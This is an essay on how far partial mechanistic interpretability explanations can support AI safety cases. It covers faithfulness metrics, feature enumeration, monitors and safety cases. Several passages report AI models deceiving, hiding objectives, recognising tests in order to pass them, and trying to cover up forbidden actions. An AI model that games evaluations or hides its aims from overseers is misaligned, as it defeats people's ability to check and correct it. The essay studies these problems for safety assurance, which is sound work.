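# What partially faithful mechanistic explanations can support in AI safety assurance

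## Partial explanations, faithfulness scores and safety claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write these computations. Training produces them by adjusting the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until the network does its task well. Anyone with the weights can reproduce every step of the arithmetic and still have little idea why the network answers as it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

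A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and how, precise enough to predict what the network will do. Most such explanations are partial. They reproduce much of the behaviour but leave a remainder of behaviour or internal computation that they do not account for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists incompleteness first among the field's limitations. A researcher can find a real causal pathway and still be unable to tell whether it produces the behaviour alone or together with other pathways. This complicates any argument that an AI system is safe, because the dangerous behaviour might be in the remainder.

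### A small network and its explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny networks to return the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network is a transformer, the type used in today's language models, with a single attention head. An attention head gives every item in the input a weight and combines the items in proportion to those weights. On average, the networks answer correctly for 99.92% of lists.

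The explanation has two steps, attending to the largest number and then copying it. The weight the head gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. In the list 12, 40, 7, 33, the number 40 therefore gets more than 5,000 times the weight of 33, and the head's output comes almost entirely from 40. The copying step then raises the score of 40 among the 64 possible answers.

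Gross and colleagues also tested the part of the head's weighting that depends on a number's position in the list, which the explanation leaves out. When they set that part to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so ignoring it does not reduce average accuracy.

In the copying step, however, the head reliably gives the highest score to the number it attended to only if that number is above roughly 6. If all four numbers in a list are smaller than that, "attend, then copy" no longer guarantees the right answer. Such lists make up about 0.01% of the total. The network may still get them right by some route that the explanation does not describe. Its behavior on these lists is a small example of a remainder, and an unusually convenient one because anyone can list the inputs it covers.

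### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A *feature* is a direction or unit in a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that stands for a recognisable concept, such as the colour blue. Researchers often look for directions rather than single neurons because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that turning the feature up or down should change the behaviour associated with the concept.

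A *circuit* is a set of connected internal components said to carry out a particular behaviour. The best-known one comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes sentences like "After Anna and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features. It turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then turns z back into an approximation of h. Training minimises

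‖h − approximation‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the squared term keeps the approximation close to h, the other term keeps most of z at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Some error is normally left over. Whatever information sits in that error is missing from any explanation built on the features.

*Ablation* means disabling a component to see what changes. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input (resampling).

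*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the network into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. In the clean run, the network processes the original prompt and the researcher stores all its activations. The corrupt run uses an altered prompt that lacks the information of interest. In the patch run, the researcher repeats one of these runs, replacing only one component's activation with its value from the other. Putting a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and putting a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient.

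### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm, such as "attend to the largest, then copy it", counts as a true, simplified description of the matrix multiplications that make up a network. In the version that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out, a researcher first writes down an alignment, which assigns each variable in the algorithm to a set of internal states in the network. The researcher then performs a test called an *interchange intervention*, which runs the network on a base input but sets the aligned states to the values they take on a different, source input. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

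Their worked example uses two pairs of shapes. The right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, then the second, and then whether the two verdicts agree.

In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair does not match and the second does, so the answer is also False. If the algorithm runs on the base but uses the source's result for the first pair, both pairs count as mismatched and the answer is True. If certain neurons hold the result for the first pair, copying their values from the source run into the base run should also change the network's answer to True, even though neither input produces that answer by itself. A lookup table of inputs and answers could not predict this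 change.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. At 100%, the algorithm exactly abstracts the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes any lower score as approximate abstraction, with the score indicating the degree. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures how often the network and the algorithm agree without intervention.

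With three possible shapes in each of four positions, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to pair a base input with a source input. Geiger and colleagues set their network's weights by hand and confirmed a match on every swap, including the 531,441 cases in which the two swapped values come from separate sources. A language model has too many possible inputs to test every swap, so a published accuracy is an estimate from a sample the researchers chose.

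Geiger and colleagues treat every graded score of this kind as the result of three choices: how to measure similarity, which interventions to test and with what probability, and which summary statistic to use. The choice of statistic matters a good deal for safety, because an average describes typical inputs, while a worst-case result has to hold for every input in a stated set. Interchange intervention accuracy is an average, but earlier work on approximate abstraction used the largest mismatch. Geiger and colleagues do not choose between the two in general, but they remark that safety might demand a perfectly faithful interpretation on some domains of input while other domains matter less.

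### Four measurements that share a name

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, measured on a stated set of inputs and interventions. Researchers use this word, or similar terms, for at least four different measurements.

An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if its outputs match the network's. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw this distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

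An explanation can easily match a network's outputs without describing its mechanism correctly. Suppose somebody says the largest-number network goes through the list from left to right and keeps the largest number so far. That procedure is right on every list, so it agrees with the network on the 99.92% of lists that the network gets right. But it misdescribes the mechanism, because the attention head at the last position weighs all four numbers in one step.

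**Matching under intervention.** An interchange test exposes the mistake. The natural place to look for "the largest of the first two numbers" is the network's state at the second position, after the head has run. The network's final answer doesn't depend on that state, so swapping in the state from another list leaves the answer unchanged. In the left-to-right procedure, the equivalent swap often changes the answer. The two agree only if the largest of six numbers (the old first pair, the new first pair and the two numbers not swapped) is one of the two not swapped. For random lists (ignoring ties), this happens a third of the time, so the same explanation scores 99.92% on outputs and about 33% under intervention.

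**Recovering loss.** Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, so lower is better. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers put the approximate activations in place of the real ones and ask how much of the network's performance survives, relative to destroying those activations altogether:

loss recovered = (loss when ablated − loss with approximation) / (loss when ablated − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the approximation raises it to 2.4, and ablation raises it to 10.0. The recovery is then 7.6/8.0, or 95%. If the baseline is instead a gentler form of ablation that raises the loss only to 4.0, the recovery falls to 1.6/2.0, or 80%, even though the approximation and its errors are the same.

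**Containing every component that matters.** This is completeness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores circuits with a pair of formulas, in which each term is an average performance on the task:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole network − everything ablated)

completeness = (everything except the circuit − everything ablated) / (whole network − everything ablated)

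A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The zero looks odd at first, but it means that once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network cannot do the task. (Barez and colleagues use "completeness" differently, for how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for, which is closer to loss recovery.)

Suppose a network scores 90 on some task, and 10 with everything ablated. A researcher finds a circuit that scores 88 by itself, so its faithfulness is 78/80, or 0.975. The researcher then ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, which scores 74. Completeness is 64/80, or 0.80, when it should be near zero. The network has a second route to the same answers, nearly as good as the one in the explanation, and the researcher could not have known this from the faithfulness score. Redundant routes like this occur in real networks. Wang and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuit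 for faithfulness, completeness and minimality (having no unneeded parts), and reported that these criteria supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

Scores can also conflict when they are supposed to measure nearly the same thing. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired circuits of equal size that four automated methods had found for four language-model tasks. They checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score in each pair also reproduced the network's own answers better on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the higher-scoring circuit did worse.

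They partly blame the intervention. Replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements. When they restored selected original signals, 96 of 100 hand-picked reversals disappeared. However, their test on fresh prompts also runs each circuit with the rest of the network resampled, so it compares two intervention-based measures without checking either against the network's true mechanism.

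Bayat Makou and colleagues found an even larger effect from an easily missed choice about which connections to keep. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of the components in a circuit, while others keep only the connections that the discovery method selected. On a simple copying task in five language models, keeping every outgoing connection raised the measured accuracy of circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points. A statement such as "this explanation is 95% faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers removed, what they replaced it with, and which inputs they used. Even with those details, it is a separate question what the score implies about rare harm.

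### Safety cases and three strengths of claim

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of cars, medical systems and other safety-critical products have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks for advanced AI.

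A safety case begins by identifying hazards. Here, a *hazard* is the specific harmful behaviour that the argument is meant to exclude or limit, and a *safety claim* is a statement that the case tries to establish about that hazard. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step of the argument if true.

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to rely on a developer's failure to find problems at deployment. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step among many. Mechanistic explanations are appealing largely for this reason, since they offer a way to argue from how a system works as well as from how it has behaved so far. But nobody designed the mechanisms in a trained network, so researchers have to recover them afterwards, and usually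 recover only some.

Suppose the hazard is that an AI coding assistant inserts a hidden security flaw into the software it writes. A safety case might include three claims about this hazard, each stronger than the last.

*This mechanism exists.* The assistant has a feature that becomes active when code contains a security hole, and a circuit that uses the feature to produce a warning. A researcher can support this claim by intervening on the feature and the circuit, and finding other mechanisms would not make it false. But the claim is modest, because the assistant could also have another mechanism through which it writes insecure code without giving a warning.

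*This behaviour is rare in this use.* An example is the claim that, among the requests one company's programmers actually send, fewer than one answer in a million contains a hidden hole. Whether such a claim is true depends on the inputs. The largest-number networks' 99.92% accuracy, for instance, holds for lists drawn evenly from all the possibilities. If a user enters only numbers below 7, every input falls in the region where the copying step may fail, so the 99.92% figure can't be used to estimate the accuracy that user will see.

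*This behaviour never occurs.* For every input in a stated set, including inputs an attacker has designed, the assistant does not write a hidden security hole. One counterexample refutes this claim. Gross and colleagues could check every input to their model by brute force, because each input was a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and there are only 16,777,216 such lists. Nobody can check every prompt to a coding assistant, so supporting the claim would require an argument about the mechanism that covers untried prompts.

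The question is which of these three claims an explanation with a remainder can support.

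## The view that only near-complete explanations support safety claims

A partial explanation can support the claim that a mechanism exists. On one view, it cannot support the claim that a behaviour never occurs unless the unexplained part is so small that the explanation is practically complete. Few researchers state this as a strict rule. It is mostly implicit in the goals some of them have set, which concern the absence of harm. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the long-term aims of Anthropic's interpretability research, Olah (2023) wrote, "For safety, we want to make claims like 'a model will never lie'". Olah added that machine learning normally deals in averages, while the safety concern is the worst case, on inputs unlike those in training.

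### The argument from claims of absence

The argument behind the view has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A claim of absence covers the whole network. "This network has no mechanism that inserts hidden security flaws" is false if one such mechanism exists anywhere in it.
2. The hazard may be rare. A mechanism that hardly ever acts adds almost nothing to an average score, so an explanation can omit it and still score very well.
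3. Nothing guarantees that the mechanism lies in the part of the network that researchers examined.
4. An incomplete explanation therefore leaves the claim open.

The first premise is a point of logic that also holds outside AI. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests how language models answer questions about documents, illustrates it with a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase in the question. The justified answer is "no" if the list is complete for the question, but "unknown" if the list is partial or complete only for a narrower question, even though the titles are the same.

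For the second premise, suppose a coding assistant inserts a hidden flaw into one answer in a million. An explanation that correctly predicts every other answer scores 99.9999% and misses the hazard. Rarity also makes the mechanism hard to find. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* introduces draft safety cases by Roger Grosse, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. One of them relies on finding "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If those features activate more than a handful of times in deployment, the company withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that these features must almost never activate in ordinary use, but automated labelling currently needs examples of a feature activating to identify what the feature represents.

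*The Secret Agenda* (2025) bears on the third premise. It examined which features were active while language models played a game in which they often lied. The features came from GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders with automatically generated labels. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. A team that had checked only the features with "deception" in their labels would usually have found nothing while the model was lying. The labels may be bad, or the features may respond to text about deception and not to the act of deceiving. In either case, choosing features by label did not ensure that the examined part of the model included the hazard.

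### Partial coverage

Barez and colleagues think false confidence may be the most insidious risk of interpretability. In their hypothetical example, a team analyses 30% of a network's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, but there could be one in the other 70%. The example makes the large assumption that somebody can measure the 30%.

In a second example, a team examines a model after some safety training. The team checks the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is now safer. But features with harmless descriptions can also contribute to deception, and the team didn't check those.

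Barez and colleagues then warn against three mistaken inferences:

- **From reconstruction to computation.** A sparse autoencoder may reproduce a network's activations accurately by a different algorithm from the one the network uses.
- **From sufficiency to completeness.** A circuit may be enough to produce the behaviour on the test examples and still miss edge cases, redundant pathways or variations that depend on context.
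- **From plausibility to faithfulness.** A feature may have a clear human meaning and play no part in the network's later computation.

Each mistake makes the examined part look larger than it is. A team that counts every well-reconstructed activation as explained could report 30% coverage but understand much less. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends checking for missing pathways with stress tests on families of prompts designed to expose alternative mechanisms. These tests may miss alternatives that nobody thought to design prompts for. Careful explanations can also turn out to be incomplete for less obvious reasons, as happened twice with networks trained on group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic).

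Barez and colleagues advise teams to state coverage with every finding, including what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations they examined and which tools they used. For example, a team should report that its search found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. Attribution scores estimate how much each component contributed to an output.

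That wording is much better, and it also makes a problem with the search easier to see. A component gets a high attribution score if it matters on the inputs under study, so a mechanism that is inactive on those inputs would rank near the bottom, among the 90% of components that nobody examined. Ranking by attribution is a sensible way to explain typical behaviour with limited effort, but it is a very poor way to find mechanisms that are rarely active.

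### Checking every feature for danger

One response to partial coverage is to seek a complete list of a network's features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a version of this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Superposition is a network's use of overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. They wrote that it was unclear how anyone could show that a model will never "deliberately deceive", and they saw listing all of its features as the most promising tool. A complete list would let researchers make statements that begin "for every feature in this network". Researchers might then be able to argue that certain kinds of circuit do not exist, and perhaps catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

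In a network without superposition, the features would be easy to list because each neuron would be a feature. Otherwise, researchers have to recover the features from the overlapping directions or train a network with less superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought either approach would work on their toy models but would be very difficult on large language models.

They also noted in a footnote that a complete list of features would not be quite enough. A model that represents the world has to represent deception too, for example to follow the plot of a novel, so "this model has no deception feature" is the wrong claim to hope for. A better claim would be that no deception feature takes part in specified circuits. To support that, researchers would need to know how the features connect as well as what they are.

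Two years later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The features included ones for developing biological weapons, scam emails, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Templeton and colleagues did not find this surprising, given the model's training data, and were more interested in when such features activate.

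The researchers did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of how many there were and no way to tell when they had found them all. They thought that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah roughly estimated the gap. An autoencoder with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred of these. This suggests that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah called them the "dark matter" of neural networks and thought that, barring a breakthrough, features beyond some level of rarity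 might be effectively impossible to find. He also considered rare features less important because they are uncommon, which is reasonable if the aim is to account for most of what a model does. But a claim that something is absent from a model may need to rule out a rare feature.

Other researchers doubted the plan itself, which some of them call "enumerative safety". In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, Charbel agrees that examining random bits of a model will not be enough, but objects that the procedure for enumerating every type of feature is very poorly specified. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions one of the plan's assumptions, roughly that everything a network computes can be divided into features. If some computation does not divide that way, researchers could check every feature and still miss it.

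### The current case for complete reverse engineering

The broader ambition of near-complete explanation has persisted despite the difficulties with listing features. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to a precise MRI that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* says that mechanistic interpretability seeks to "completely reverse engineer" a model's computations, but concedes that it has so far been less immediately useful than reading models' written reasoning. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues put the worst-case standard in the title of their 2026 paper, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*.

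The fullest recent defence of this view is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity. Gao gives two reasons to want full understanding, even though less ambitious methods are useful sooner. First, some questions about a model, such as whether it is scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own), are hard to settle from its external behaviour. Gao compares external tests to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which quickly reveals wrong assumptions the programmer did not know about. Second, future systems will probably look very different from today's, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

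Gao also reports progress. The 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit have 1,664 channels in total, 64 in each, and the explanation leaves out the network's other main type of layer. Gao's team trained new models in which most connections are absent, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team built the newer models to be interpretable. Even in those models, randomly chosen neurons are generally much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

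This is a good case for pursuing full understanding, but it does not show that anything less is worthless as evidence, and Gao does not claim that it does. That stricter conclusion has to come from the argument about absence.

### One hazard in a limited use

A narrower safety claim might be that the assistant does not insert a hidden flaw when one company's programmers ask for changes to its web pages. Supporting that claim does not require explaining how the network writes poetry. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) formalizes this idea by treating faithfulness as relative to what the interpreter cares about, so an explanation can be accurate on a chosen set of inputs and less accurate elsewhere. The largest-number networks from the previous section are a simple example. If a user never enters a list in which all four numbers are very small, the weakness in the explanation's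 copying step does not matter.

The premise that a claim of absence covers the whole network is only somewhat weaker here. A standard transformer runs all its layers on every request, so components that researchers associate with poetry also run when it edits a web page. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that answering even one specific question perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the AI invalidates the answer, and concluded that full understanding is unattainable. The commenter added that less perfect arguments also run into trouble in practice, because of self-repair (some components compensate when a researcher disables others) and "negative heads", which push against the answer that other heads support.

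Still, showing that the rest of a network makes no difference can be much easier than explaining it. The largest-number networks can only output a number from 0 to 63, so they cannot send an email, whatever their unexplained parts are doing. The premise about location fails in this example because the limit on outputs guarantees that the hazard is not in the unexamined part. A proof that bounds the effect of the unexplained part would provide the same guarantee. The argument leaves out such guarantees because it is based on the assumption that the explanation is the only evidence available.

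The premise about rarity also depends on the claim, and the argument applies fully only to claims that something never happens. If the claim is that fewer than one answer in a million contains a hidden flaw, a mechanism that acts once in a billion answers does not make that claim false.

A safety claim about a limited use also depends on the use staying limited. An assistant that reads code or documentation from the internet takes some of its input from strangers, one of whom may be trying to trigger the hazard. Elhage and colleagues considered a narrow approach of this sort after observing that features that occur together tend not to overlap, so a network might be easier to understand on one narrow kind of input at a time. They thought this was unlikely to be enough for safety, which needs explanations that hold across the full range of inputs and beyond it. That seems right for a general-purpose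 assistant, but a safety claim about a network behind a strict filter doesn't require explanations that broad.

### How complete is near-complete?

The field has no agreed threshold, and Gao says there is no watertight definition of full understanding. Gao would measure progress with demanding tests. One replaces a model's activations with activations simulated from the written explanations of its features, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another, *causal scrubbing*, replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests that researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones.

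*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggests a different measure, the share of a model's performance that an explanation accounts for, and gives current work's failure to explain much of that performance as one reason for scepticism about the field. This is a fair test of scientific progress, but it is weak as a safety threshold because a rare hazard hardly affects performance. The argument about absence began with the same problem.

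Researchers have definite targets for single circuits. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", after which a small model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. The paper's method ranks neurons by how much they affect that probability and adds them to a circuit until it meets criteria for both faithfulness and completeness. But the circuit is complete only for one word after one prompt, and even many perfect circuits of this kind would not show that the network has no others.

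Some papers describe a learned algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines one such case and finds that the wording is stronger than the ablations and weight analysis can justify. It also finds the result well supported, because several groups replicated it in a tightly constrained mathematical setting. Language models operate in far less constrained settings.

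Probably no percentage could work as a threshold. Gao's circuits suggest that a simple behaviour may need only about six units. If researchers had explained 99.99% of a network with a million units, the remaining 100 could hold more than a dozen circuits of that size. Writing a subtle security flaw probably takes many more units than completing a simple pattern, and ordinary models are less tidy than Gao's. But a harmful circuit could mostly reuse parts that researchers have already explained, such as those for writing code, and add very few units of its own. A useful threshold would have to be based on how much the unexplained part could contribute to a particular hazard, which a percentage does not measure.

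### Does the standard rule out too much?

Nobody has a near-complete explanation of a large model, so if a claim of absence requires one, no developer can currently support such a claim from a model's internals. Other kinds of evidence have gaps too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme. The reviewers found the safety case incomplete because it did not precisely define terms such as "severe harm", justify some of its steps, or answer several defeaters. Grosse wrote that none of his three sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". If every existing system fails a standard, a regulator cannot use that standard to decide which system is safer.

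Barez and colleagues report a related objection, that insisting on complete understanding before deployment may be impractical and even counterproductive, because it would delay useful applications and the real-world feedback that safety researchers learn from. They favour letting developers deploy systems that meet "rigorously defined pragmatic thresholds", with exceptions for special cases such as high-stakes domains. These exceptions are important because high-stakes domains are where people most want to be able to claim that a system will never behave in a particular way.

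The reply is that some current claims may deserve to fail. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it, so more tests of the same kind cannot tell them apart. They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is not of a kind that supports the claim. A fragile claim may well be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is.

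Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has some capability, or to bound its bias and robustness. But they think claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive require evidence from inside the model, and that interpretability is not yet mature enough to settle those claims by itself.

The strict standard seems right for claims of that kind. A developer who cannot exclude a hidden objective should not claim there is none. But the standard does not cover what to do in the meantime, and Seth and Sankarapu do not propose waiting for complete explanations. They want legal texts to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and outside evaluators to have enough access to use three partial methods: activation patching, comparing models before and after training, and linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations).

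## The view that partial explanations raise confidence

Developers release models that nobody can fully explain, so people have to judge the safety of those models from whatever evidence exists. Many interpretability researchers think that evidence should include partial explanations. A partial explanation can give a reason to think a hazard is less likely, even when it cannot prove the hazard is absent, or it can show that a reassuring test result was wrong.

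### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued for this position in May 2025, writing in a personal capacity. He had previously believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, because a deceptive AI can tell its overseers whatever they want to hear but would have a much harder time faking its internal computations.

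Nanda now regards this argument as an "isolated demand for rigor", because it applies a high standard to behavioural tests, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and assumes that interpretability can meet it. Nanda expects neither to meet it for systems far more intelligent than people without a research breakthrough. In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and saw no realistic prospect of "robust guarantees".

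Nanda concedes to the strict view that sparse autoencoders and similar tools miss things, and that researchers have no known right answer to check their findings against. Nanda also grants that networks seem to have some clean structure together with a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned behaviour. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but is not sure.

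A lot depends on that guess. Sustained deception probably needs planning and a working model of what other people believe, so it may well use a network's best-developed machinery. But a coding assistant that inserts a flaw whenever a prompt contains one odd phrase could rely on the kind of special case that ends up in the tail. Recent evidence of clean structure doesn't settle this. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses a finding by the company Goodfire, which studied networks that send each input through only a few of many subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in those subnetworks raised the loss by only 2.9%, so a small share of the activations accounts for most of the networks' performance. But a small rise in average loss gives little assurance about behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the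 training data, and testingthewaters points out that anticipating bad behaviour in such situations was one of the field's original motives.

Nanda's other large concession is about proving a negative. A researcher who looks for a deception circuit and finds none may simply have missed it, and nobody knows whether ruling one out would take an understanding of 90% of the model or 99.99%. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, and thinks a failure to demonstrate it is weak evidence of safety. (How weak depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find.)

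Nanda still thinks internal evidence is worth having because its errors differ from those of behavioural tests. A coding assistant that recognises tests and behaves well in them will pass every one, but a probe on its activations might detect that it has recognised a test. Such a probe could miss half of all bad cases and still be useful if it catches some that the other checks miss.

Probes also take very little compute to run, so Nanda suggests using them as a first filter that triggers a more compute-intensive check, such as having a second language model read the first one's written reasoning. Interpretability tools can also help researchers investigate strange behaviour after the fact. If a model puts a vulnerability into important code, researchers may use these tools to find a possible cause that nobody had considered, then test it by other means. This seems to me the safest of the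 uses, because a wrong explanation wastes only the time it takes to refute it.

One reader of Nanda's argument went further, proposing that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could replace the model with the part they understood and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Nanda disagreed, at least given what researchers currently count as understanding. The supposedly understood part could still carry information that nobody had noticed, for example in the exact strengths of its features, and many rules that make sense individually might do something unexpected in combination. Another reader agreed with the proposal in principle, but replied that no existing explanation comes anywhere near 99.9%.

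### Changes of priority at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. Its reasons included disappointing progress and the difficulty most existing techniques had with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and complex environments. The team would instead choose problems that bear directly on safety, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately given a model.

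The team's main example came from Anthropic's existing alignment tests, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique known as steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

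The researchers needed only one direction for this, not an account of the rest of the network. The result was enough to show that nobody should rely on the 0%, although the 8% is not a precise estimate of how the model behaves in real use, because steering only partly removed the awareness and may have had other effects. Here a partial explanation was valuable because it lowered confidence in the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also draws the lesson that simple steering worked better than more complex techniques.

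Google DeepMind's team attributes the field's successes so far to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and reduced their error, but could not tell what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low it would have to be for a given purpose. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary ones, but they mostly did not.

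Some readers disliked the change. One complained that much of AI safety research had become "marginalist" and no longer aimed to solve misalignment. Another replied that most progress comes from marginal improvements. They disagree about how researchers should spend their time, and the answer doesn't affect how strong a particular partial explanation is as evidence.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic needs to investigate cases in which its models have misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend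 on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

The other reason is that the alternative to interpretability in Nanda's argument is getting worse. In May 2025 Nanda considered reading a model's written reasoning easier and probably better than interpretability for early powerful systems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If this continues, internal evidence will become more valuable even if interpretability tools do not improve.

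The tools have improved at translating activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation closely. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers corroborated such findings with independent methods.

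They had good reason to, because nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being faithful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the change in priorities, objects that the model writing the descriptions can hallucinate the thoughts an overseer wants to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Even a correct description gives only the content of an activation, not how the network computed that content or what it does with it, so it falls short of a mechanistic explanation.

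Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda had proposed a similar secondary role for them.

### Complete about what?

An incomplete account of a system can still fully explain something the system does. For example, a driver can understand that a car stopped because its tank was empty without knowing how the radio works.

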